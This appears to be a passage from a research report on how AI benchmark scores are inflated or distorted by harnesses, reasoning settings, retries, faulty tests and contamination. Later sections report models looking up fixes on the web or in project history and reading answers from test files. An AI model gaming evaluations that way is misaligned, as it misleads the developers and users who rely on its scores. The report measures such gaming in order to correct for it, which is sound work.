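With instructions rewritten by GEPA, which changes nothing else, the agent did better on the practised tasks and worse on the new ones. Over all 22 tasks it scored 54.5 per cent, against 56.8 per cent for the original agent. That is a difference of one run in 44, and even the three-run gap on the new tasks could easily be luck. The rewritten instructions are better evidence of overfitting, because they had grown from 5 lines to 103 and were organised as lessons about individual tasks, with details that appeared to come straight from those tasks.

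The other two optimisers made general changes, and their agents did better on the new tasks than the original agent. Meta Harness, for instance, improved how the agent detects that a command has finished. Wang and colleagues work at RELAI, the company that makes RELAI-VCL, and they emphasise that it led at every stage they measured. On the new tasks alone, though, Meta Harness had one more success than RELAI-VCL. In a second round of optimisation that included the new tasks, Meta Harness's pass rate on all 22 tasks fell from 68.2 to 59.1 per cent. RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. The researchers think this also filters out narrow tricks, but 22 tasks with two runs each are too few to confirm it.

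### Does practice on many tasks produce general skill?

Several experiments from 2026 support the opposite case, that RL on enough varied tasks teaches a model to do software work in general. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes RL on software repair tasks, with every project that appears in SWE-bench Verified removed from the training set. After training, the model resolved 47.9 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, up from 31.3 per cent, averaged over four attempts. The gain therefore did not come from practising on the benchmark's own projects, but some of it could be skill at the task format, which was the same in training and testing.

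In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, a public collection in the SWE-bench format, and evaluated it on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Neither benchmark shares a project with the training tasks, but Pro also differs from them in programming languages, harness and budget. Beforehand, they had used two language models to look for SWE-Gym tests that might reject a correct fix, and to check each suspicion by writing and running an alternative fix. The models flagged such a test in 55 per cent of the tasks they judged. Two of the authors checked a sample of 45 flagged tests, and both agreed with the models on 33.

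| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, without those the base model never solved | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |

These percentages, from Zhang and colleagues, are averages over three runs, and runs on the same data typically differed by one to three points. Training on the original tasks raised the Verified score by 3 points and did not change the Pro score. Dropping the tasks that the base model never solved, a common shortcut for cleaning up training data, raised Verified a little more but lowered Pro. Both would have looked like progress on Verified alone. Only the audited tasks raised both scores. The researchers also chose which saved version of each model to evaluate by its score on 100 further Verified tasks, which may slightly favour that benchmark.

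One of their examples shows how a faulty test can teach a narrow habit. The task was to add a warning to pandas, a Python library for data analysis, that a certain kind of input would no longer work. The issue didn't specify the wording, but the hidden test required the developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four others failed only because their wording differed. RL then made the model more likely to reproduce the original text, a habit that has little to do with repairing software.

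The largest reported transfer comes from Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 tasks written by experts, 1,000 in the SWE-bench format and 700 in the Terminal-Bench format. Each attempt earned a reward equal to the share of requested checks it passed, so 3 out of 12 earned 0.25, but it earned nothing if it broke any part of the software that had worked before.

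| Benchmark | Before RL | After RL | Released after Surge AI collected its training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.1 | 64.8 | No |
| DeepSWE | 31.0 | 43.4 | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4 | 82.0 | No |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4 | 12.1 | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0 | 7.6 | Yes |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0 | 25.0 | Yes |

Percentage scores rose on all six benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks did not exist when Surge AI gathered its tasks, so the task writers could not have copied them. SWE-Marathon differs most from the training material. Its tasks involve building complete systems over several hours, and Mehta and colleagues ran it in a harness they had not used in training. It has only 20 tasks, though, and the gain was four more successes. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so the two count as one piece of evidence. When the researchers pooled the three independent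 sets of newer tasks, the improvement was larger than chance would readily explain (p = 0.004).

Mehta and colleagues also looked at tasks the model had newly learned to solve, comparing its work before and after training. In one, a list of 20 requirements asked for two functions to belong to a particular object. The original model built nearly everything but put the functions elsewhere, and passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model put the functions in the right place and passed every test. On DeepSWE, the median failed attempt by the original model had passed 86 per cent of its target tests. The researchers conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and had learned to finish a job and check it against the instructions. They chose these examples from successes, so the examples illustrate the gains but not what went wrong elsewhere.

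Surge AI sells data and RL environments and used its own task collections in the study, so it has a commercial interest in finding that such training transfers. Each score after training comes from a single run. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the company compared that run with a starting score published by another organisation. On DeepSWE it measured the starting score itself and got 26.5 per cent, rather than the published 31.0. Differences between runs or between organisations' measurements could explain a few points of any gain, but probably not all of the 12 points gained on DeepSWE or the nearly 15 on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

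Training on one kind of work can even improve performance on another. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), also from Surge AI, Ritchie, Mehta and two co-authors trained a model on 363 office tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and managing calendars, and no software tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. The researchers attribute the gain to a skill that both kinds of work require, keeping track of a long job with many steps.

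Even lessons drawn from a benchmark can transfer to other tasks. *XRepoSkill* (Guo, Zhou et al., 2026) extracted written rules for agents from published attempts at SWE-bench Verified, keeping a rule only if the behaviour it described recurred in several projects. An agent that followed these rules resolved 10.3 percentage points more DeepSWE tasks than the same agent without them, and none of the projects in that test appeared in the attempts the rules came from. GEPA's notes on Terminal-Bench also came from benchmark attempts, but they were specific to individual tasks.

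Zhang's and Mehta's experiments both used tasks in the SWE-bench format, but practice transferred much better in one than in the other. The format alone therefore cannot be what makes benchmark training narrow. The experiments differed in model size, reward, task variety and how the tasks were written, so comparing them doesn't show which of these mattered most. Zhang's own comparison suggests that accurate grading helps practice transfer, since training produced no gain on SWE-bench Pro before the tasks were audited and a gain of about 2.4 points after.

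These results weaken Sutskever's explanation but don't refute it. RL on coding tasks can improve a model on coding tasks it has never seen, and on a benchmark that nobody could have trained for. But almost all of these tests gave the model a written request and graded the result automatically. A model that has learned to satisfy every line of a detailed specification may do less well when a colleague's request leaves many requirements unstated. Settling that requires evidence from real work. Chetan Rane, who runs Scale AI's work on agents and environments, told Kantrowitz that there was proof of some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations". One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks were easy to make but carried over less well to other abilities.

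### What labs disclose about their training tasks

Outsiders can seldom see which environments went into a commercial model. Barber and Denain report that the market operates largely in private and that some labs build environments in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Even the sellers know little about how customers use their environments. One founder said it would be pretty hard to answer whether customers used them for RL or to collect good examples for supervised training. The best-known figure for a lab's spending on environments comes from a September 2025 report by The Information, which said Anthropic had discussed paying more than $1 billion over a year.

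Job advertisements and partnerships offer indirect evidence of how labs make training tasks. Anthropic and xAI have advertised jobs for people who build training environments. Anthropic has announced a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has partnered with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help create training tasks, but they don't know the details.

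Researchers who publish their training methods tend to disclose much more. Zhang and colleagues released their training tasks along with the evidence for each verdict in their audit. Mehta and colleagues checked all 1,700 tasks against the six benchmarks and reported no overlap, although readers cannot check the company's claim.

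## Raising a score without changing the model

A lab can raise its model's score after training has ended, because it usually chooses the harness, the budget and the number of attempts when it tests its own model. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean bringing out what a model can already do. Some elicitation gives the model conditions it would also have in ordinary use, and some helps on only one test.

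### Instructions and tools

SWE-agent, a harness from 2024, replaced the ordinary Linux command line with commands designed for language models to search a project, view part of a file and edit it. Marie (2026) reports in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that this change raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo by 10.7 percentage points.

Newer models' scores also depend on their tools. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. By comparison, papers often present a gain of 2 to 4 points as a meaningful advance.

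Models tend to score higher in a harness built for one kind of task than in a general one. Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models in both kinds. The specialised harness gave the higher score in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent reproduces the results of published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

The best harness for one model may be a poor one for another. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday tasks, ran eleven models in five harnesses. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2 per cent in Claude Code, a rival's harness, compared with an average 8.2 points higher across all five. In *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, the median gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 8.6 points.

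The choice of model still matters much more than the harness on average. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that, across many benchmarks, the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. But that range runs from the weakest model to the strongest. The leading labs' models are much closer together, so the harness can decide their order. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark.

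### Memory and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long task may exceed that limit. The harness then has to drop or shorten part of the record. The clearest measurements of how much this matters come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes original puzzle games, each with at least six levels and displayed as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The model is not given the rules or the goal. It presses a key or clicks on a cell, sees what changed, and chooses its next action. The score compares the number of actions it needed on each level with a human baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning at length between them does not lower the score.

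In July 2026 OpenAI looked into why its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

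OpenAI replaced these features with two settings from its own products. With retained reasoning, the model's private reasoning stays in the conversation. With compaction, a summary replaces the older part of a conversation when it grows too long. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on those games.

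OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on the Semi-Private set of unpublished games in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the model has to decide what to write in its notes and carry forward. Astra wrote its notes in its own compact shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's maker designed for managing long conversations. For Astra, these were compaction and keeping its private reasoning between requests.

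| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two widely quoted scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are the best for each harness and come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting. With reasoning switched off, Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. Most of that gain therefore probably came from how the adapter handled the rest of the conversation.

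ARC Prize also compared Astra's actions with those of about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which is not easy to beat because it excludes those who failed. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. This is strong evidence that Astra can work out an unfamiliar game from very few actions.

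The measure covers only moves, so it leaves out cost. If the $17,332 run covered the set's 55 games once, it cost about $315 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. The finding also applies only to the adapter. Testing with the adapter may be the fairer comparison, since a person playing one of these games doesn't forget their plan after every move.

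ARC Prize said that the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its maker built for it. The foundation now publishes both scores. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can, should solve the games in the Standard harness. OpenAI had presented the release of Astra as the start of an AGI era. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

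The Standard scores show a large gain in the models themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent against Sol's 7.8. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists higher Standard scores for later models, with 70.31 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.17 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At high effort, Fable 5.2 scored 79.26 per cent in the Standard harness and 97.72 in the adapter, a much smaller gap than Astra's. So models had come to depend less on help with memory, at least for these games.

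### Reasoning effort

In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum. In the adapter, its score varied by less than two points across the same settings and was slightly higher at high effort than at maximum. The gain from more reasoning therefore depends on the harness. Extra reasoning also reduced Astra's total bill, probably because a model that solves a game in fewer moves makes fewer requests.

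More reasoning effort does not always improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared a lower and a higher effort setting in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21. Their models date from 2025, and for Anthropic's models the "high" setting allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result may not hold for newer models with far larger allowances. A lab can avoid the problem by trying every setting and publishing the best score, but luck then raises that score a little.

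### Time limits and servers

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because the agent ran out of time.

Researchers also tested whether score gaps between harnesses came from differences in speed. At the normal time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic harness. When they extended the limit to 32 times the original, most of that gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. The lower scores in Terminus-2 therefore came mostly from its slower speed.

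A token limit can also change how models rank. GLM 5.1 solved a high share of the tasks with a much smaller token budget than the other models, while GPT-5.4 needed more tokens to reach a similar share. A tight limit would favour GLM 5.1 for its efficiency, which matters to a customer who pays by the token but not to one who only needs the task done.

The server a benchmark runs on can affect the score. Anthropic noticed that its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Its servers enforced each task's recommended memory and processing power as a strict maximum and stopped any attempt that exceeded it, even briefly. The leaderboard's servers enforced the limits less strictly. Anthropic then ran one Claude model in one harness with six different resource limits (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, 2026).

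The agent scored 6 points higher under the most generous resource limits than under the strictest. Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources reduced crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashing attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing several large software packages and run out of memory under a strict limit before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

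On SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources, five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advised readers to doubt any lead under 3 points on an agentic coding benchmark unless they know that the setups match, which applies to its own launches too. Some of the gains from practice in the last section were also under 3 points, though the studies with a control group ran their comparisons under the same conditions.

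### The repair of Terminal-Bench

Scores can also rise when a benchmark's maintainers fix faulty tasks. In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team released version 2.1, which corrected 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Buchanan, who led the release, and colleagues sorted the faults into three kinds, and some tasks had more than one. In 57 per cent of the faulty tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. In one task, the tests required the agent to leave a database file unchanged down to the last byte, but the instructions didn't mention this. In 43 per cent, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since the benchmark's release. In 29 per cent, the limits on time, memory or other resources were too tight.

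The researchers ran 19 agents on both versions. Most improved, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1 points (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The two weakest agents, both below 40 per cent on the old version, scored lower on the new one. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them fair did little to help agents that rarely solved hard tasks. Some repairs also made tests stricter.

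The agents' ranking barely changed between the two versions, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order) and no agent moving more than three places. Version 2.0 had therefore been a reasonable guide to which agents were better, but it understated what most of them could do. Five tasks accounted for about 63 per cent of the total change in pass rates. The old tests for these tasks had often rejected correct solutions. Anyone who compares a new model's score on version 2.1 with an old model's score on 2.0 will mistake the effect of these repairs for progress.

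### Retries and choosing the best attempt

An agent may fail a task once and pass it the next time, so extra attempts can raise a score. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

An agent that solves a task 40 per cent of the time will solve it at least once in four attempts 87 per cent of the time. How much retries raise the score on a whole benchmark depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. An agent that always solves the same 40 per cent of tasks and never solves the others gains nothing from retries.

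One of Astra's launch scores, 99.2 per cent on SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled programs, counted success within four attempts, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. If the attempts were independent, the formula implies a single-attempt success rate of about 70 per cent if every task was equally difficult, and up to 99.2 per cent if difficulty varied. A reader can't tell where in that range Astra fell. *When Agents Fail* avoids the problem by reporting both the best and the average of four attempts.

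Retries help outside a benchmark only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer with good tests can run them on four patches and keep the one that passes. A customer who asks for a market analysis may have no such check, in which case the average score of single attempts is a better guide to the quality they can expect.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Capability Frontier* that reporting one model on a single run systematically understates what AI systems can do. They ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks, then calculated the error rate if each question went to the model most likely to answer it correctly, assuming this was known in advance. On average, the error rate was 54 per cent lower than that of the best single model. Allowing several attempts as well, with a judge that always picks a correct answer if there is one, increased the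 reduction to 82 per cent.

Fowler and colleagues estimated the selection bias in their first figure and removed it. Picking whichever model did best on a question over ten runs favours lucky models, just as releasing the best of twenty versions favours lucky versions.

But the figures are upper limits. No real selector knows beforehand which model will succeed, and the 82 per cent also assumes a judge that makes no mistakes and costs nothing. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that sells software for choosing between models. Gains were also smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agentic benchmark most like ordinary computer work, where perfect selection between models raised the score from 40.8 to 49.0 per cent and cut errors by 14 per cent. Even so, a customer who can switch between models, or check several attempts, may get better results than any single published score suggests.

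### Does the harness belong in the score?

OpenAI argues that results with retained reasoning and compaction best match real-world use, because it trains its models with both and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. For a company that builds on OpenAI's software and turns these settings on, Sol's score of 38.3 per cent with them is probably a better guide than its 13.3 per cent without them. According to The Next Web, the adapter that ARC Prize used for Astra relies on documented features that any developer can call. Rival developers can use their own equivalents, as the results for Fable 5.2 show, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to them.

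The argument is weaker for customers who don't use the maker's harness. The Next Web notes that an assembled system earned the 99.9 per cent, whereas OpenAI sells a model. Some companies run several labs' models in their own harness, where a model may do worse than its launch score, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in Claude Code. These companies would learn more from scores measured in a shared harness. But a shared harness can favour some models over others, and a crude one can make all of them look less able than they are. In a test of dangerous skills, that error would make the models seem safer than they are. There is therefore a strong case for publishing scores from both kinds of harness, as ARC Prize does.

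### Telling elicitation from tuning to one test

A new harness can raise a score by bringing out an ability that the model can use elsewhere, or by being tuned to one benchmark. A reasonable way to tell which has happened is to freeze the harness and test it on tasks its developers did not use while building it. Those tasks should come from several benchmarks of the same kind of work, because a coding harness should help on other coding tests, but there is no reason to expect it to help with booking flights. If most of the gain carries over, the harness has brought out a more general ability. If the gain appears only on the original benchmark, the developers have tuned the harness to that test.

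ARC-AGI-3 offers an extreme example of tuning. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. The ARC Prize Foundation originally kept such harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the harness's builders.

In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), models revised their own harness for a benchmark made up of games. The score changes listed for each game average a gain of 8.4 points on the five games used for development and 2.8 points on the twenty held out, which suggests that about a third of the gain carried over. But results on the held-out games ranged from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 20, and the study concluded that the revisions had brought no reliable gains.

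The Kepler harness builds a working program of each game's rules and checks it against past moves. With Claude Opus 5, it scored 100 per cent on all 25 public games. Its author had developed it on those games, so the score shows that a model with good tools can solve them, but a first attempt at unseen games would be more informative. The author recommends reporting first attempts, and disclosed that an earlier perfect run was invalid because the games' source code had leaked.

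OpenAI's settings look more like elicitation. They already existed for use in long conversations and contain nothing about the games. They helped Sol on the public set and later helped Astra on games OpenAI had not seen. The evidence still lacks a comparison on other benchmarks with the settings on and off. OpenAI says it previously traced low scores on a public benchmark to a harness that dropped the model's reasoning, but it does not name the benchmark or say how much the score changed.

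A test for benchmark tuning should not require a harness to help every company's models. Labs train their models to work with particular tools, so a harness may suit one model without being tuned to a benchmark. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), one harness led another by 14 points with a DeepSeek model, but no harness led consistently across the models tested. The study also reran each model in the same harness with nothing changed, because a gap between harnesses means little if identical runs differ by as much.

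Even a harness that passes this test can produce an unfair comparison if a lab spends weeks adapting it to its own model and runs rivals' models in a default harness. Leaderboards can add to the problem. Epoch AI's Terminal-Bench page lists only the best combination of harness and settings for each model, so a model with many submissions has more chances of a lucky high score than a model with one.

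Outsiders could run these checks, but few can afford to run them on the newest models. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra on a single benchmark cost about $359,000 in total.

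## Scores earned by finding the answer or passing a faulty test

A good harness helps a model do a task, but a model can also earn the point without doing the task. If its training data was contaminated with the fix, it may reproduce what it saw. It can look up the answer during the test if the environment has internet access or someone has left the answer in a file. A grader with weak checks will pass incorrect work, and graders can also fail correct work.

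These faults need different remedies. Cutting off internet access doesn't fix contamination, and a new task with a secret answer can still have a bad grader. SWE-bench Verified and its successor, SWE-bench Pro, had all of these problems. OpenAI recommended both benchmarks but has since withdrawn its support.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a set of 500 vetted tasks as a more reliable measure than the original benchmark. OpenAI chose them from 1,699 tasks, each of which three software engineers had independently reviewed. Scores on the new set became a standard figure in model launches.

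Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark, and published its findings that February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned. For example, the tests for a task on Pylint, a program that checks Python code, failed any solution that did not create a function called `get_annotation`. In another 26, the tests checked for features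 that the description left out. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs in one change, and the resulting task described one of them but tested for all three.

The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. If the other 362 tasks were sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6 per cent, not far above the best score at the time.

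OpenAI's method was also likely to miss tests that are too loose, because models tend to pass them. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2 per cent of the Verified tasks without a correct patch. They report that 24 per cent of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

OpenAI also found contamination. It first noticed signs when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a web framework, and its tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not in the task description. In its private reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter and the version of Django that introduced it.

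To check other companies' models as well as its own, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task and its official fix, then had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns. Another model judged how much task-specific information their replies contained, and OpenAI checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the task in at least some cases. Gemini did so when given only the task's identification code.

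This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so nobody can work out how many points came from memory. A model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out without having seen it. OpenAI reported evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, because they knew about requirements the description left out. Contamination and faulty tests therefore make each other worse, because a test that rejects most correct solutions favours a model that remembers the developers' solution.

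### The recommendation that lasted five months

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released as a harder test. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Pro's public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, while Verified's are all in Python. When OpenAI probed models for contamination on Pro, it found fewer and milder cases than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. This suggested that contamination was less of a problem on Pro, but it did not show that Pro's tests were fair.

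The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggested that OpenAI might have had a strategic reason for retiring the benchmark, since contamination can make rivals look better. But OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 was also contaminated, so OpenAI gave up a flattering score too.

Within eight months, the best models had gone from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent on Pro's public tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents that could run the tests and inspect the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated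 that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The two reviews disagreed most about tests that are too loose. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, against 4.1 per cent for the agents. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher. However, the engineers could consult the software's analysis after forming their own view, which may have nudged some of them towards agreeing with it. An independent audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. A lower figure is to be expected because tasks with loose tests are broken but can still be solved.

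If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, a model that passed only the sound ones could score at most 70 per cent, so a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those were easy to pass because their tests were loose enough to accept incomplete work. Where a test required something missing from the task description, a model could have guessed it from the surrounding code, remembered it from training or looked it up.

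Readers can't correct the old scores by counting only the sound tasks, because OpenAI didn't publish either audit's verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

### Looking up the fix

The developers' fixes for SWE-bench tasks are often still public on GitHub. NIST noted in 2025 that users of SWE-bench Verified had found agents reading a project's stored history to see later versions of its code. It also reported that Scale AI had caught models searching online for benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15 per cent.

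In June 2026 Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, published a larger study of the problem, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An agent read the records of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, without being told which had passed. It judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out in 63 per cent of the successful solutions. In 57 per cent of all attempts, the model found the merged change or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9 per cent, it found the fix in the project history that came with the task.

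Jain then reran the benchmark in a sealed environment. Cursor removed each project's history until grading and blocked the internet, except for sites needed to install software packages. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test covering several programming languages.

| Benchmark and model | Ordinary environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 73.0 |
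| SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.5 | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 |

The score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell more than any other model's on Pro. Opus 4.8's lead over it widened from 12.4 to 19.0 points once neither could look up the answer. On Multilingual the lead narrowed slightly, from 12.0 to 10.4 points, so look-ups do not always favour the weaker model.

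Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than a point on either benchmark in the sealed environment. Opus 4.8 beat it on Multilingual by 14.8 points in the ordinary environment but by only 6.0 in the sealed one, so about 60 per cent of the apparent gain between the two models disappeared. OpenAI's models showed no such growth in look-ups, and every GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 setting in the comparison lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points.

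The headline figure of 63 per cent makes the inflation look larger than it was. If 63 per cent of Opus 4.8's successes on Pro were retrieved, they supplied about 55 of its 87.1 points, yet sealing the environment removed only 14.1. The model could probably have passed most of those tasks without the look-up. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, separate three things that are easy to confuse here: whether the test exposes an answer, whether the agent uses it, and whether the score misleads as a result. They measure the last of these as

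$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

where $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score with the shortcut and $S_{\text{intended}}$ the score on the same tasks without it. For Opus 4.8 on Pro, $G$ is 87.1 − 73.0 = 14.1 points. The 63 per cent is a measure of use.

Even 14.1 is approximate. A model in a sealed environment still has what it remembers from training, so the sealed score may be too high. It also can't read ordinary documentation online, as a programmer would, so the score may be too low. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the instructions, and that the model tried to find the answer more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping. Cursor used older copies of the tasks that still included the later history, which SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed from their copies.

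Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject because it competes with the labs' own coding tools. It also uses the study to promote CursorBench, its benchmark built from private code, as less open to look-ups. Ganhotra objects that nobody outside Cursor can check CursorBench scores. But the study also reported a 20.7-point drop for Cursor's own model, a result against its commercial interest. PitchBook cited a score of 69.2 per cent for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, which is lower than even Cursor's sealed score. The harness and effort may have differed, but this comparison gives no reason to think the published score was inflated in the same way.

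Cyber security tests have the same weakness. Kouremetis, of the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 tasks and reported in *Every Model Cheats* (2026) that they passed 41.5 per cent on average but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some models searched the web for published solutions and others read the answer from the test's files. Kouremetis notes that NIST had found cheating in just 0.3 per cent of its logs on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. These estimates differ too much for any single rate to be used to correct scores on other benchmarks.

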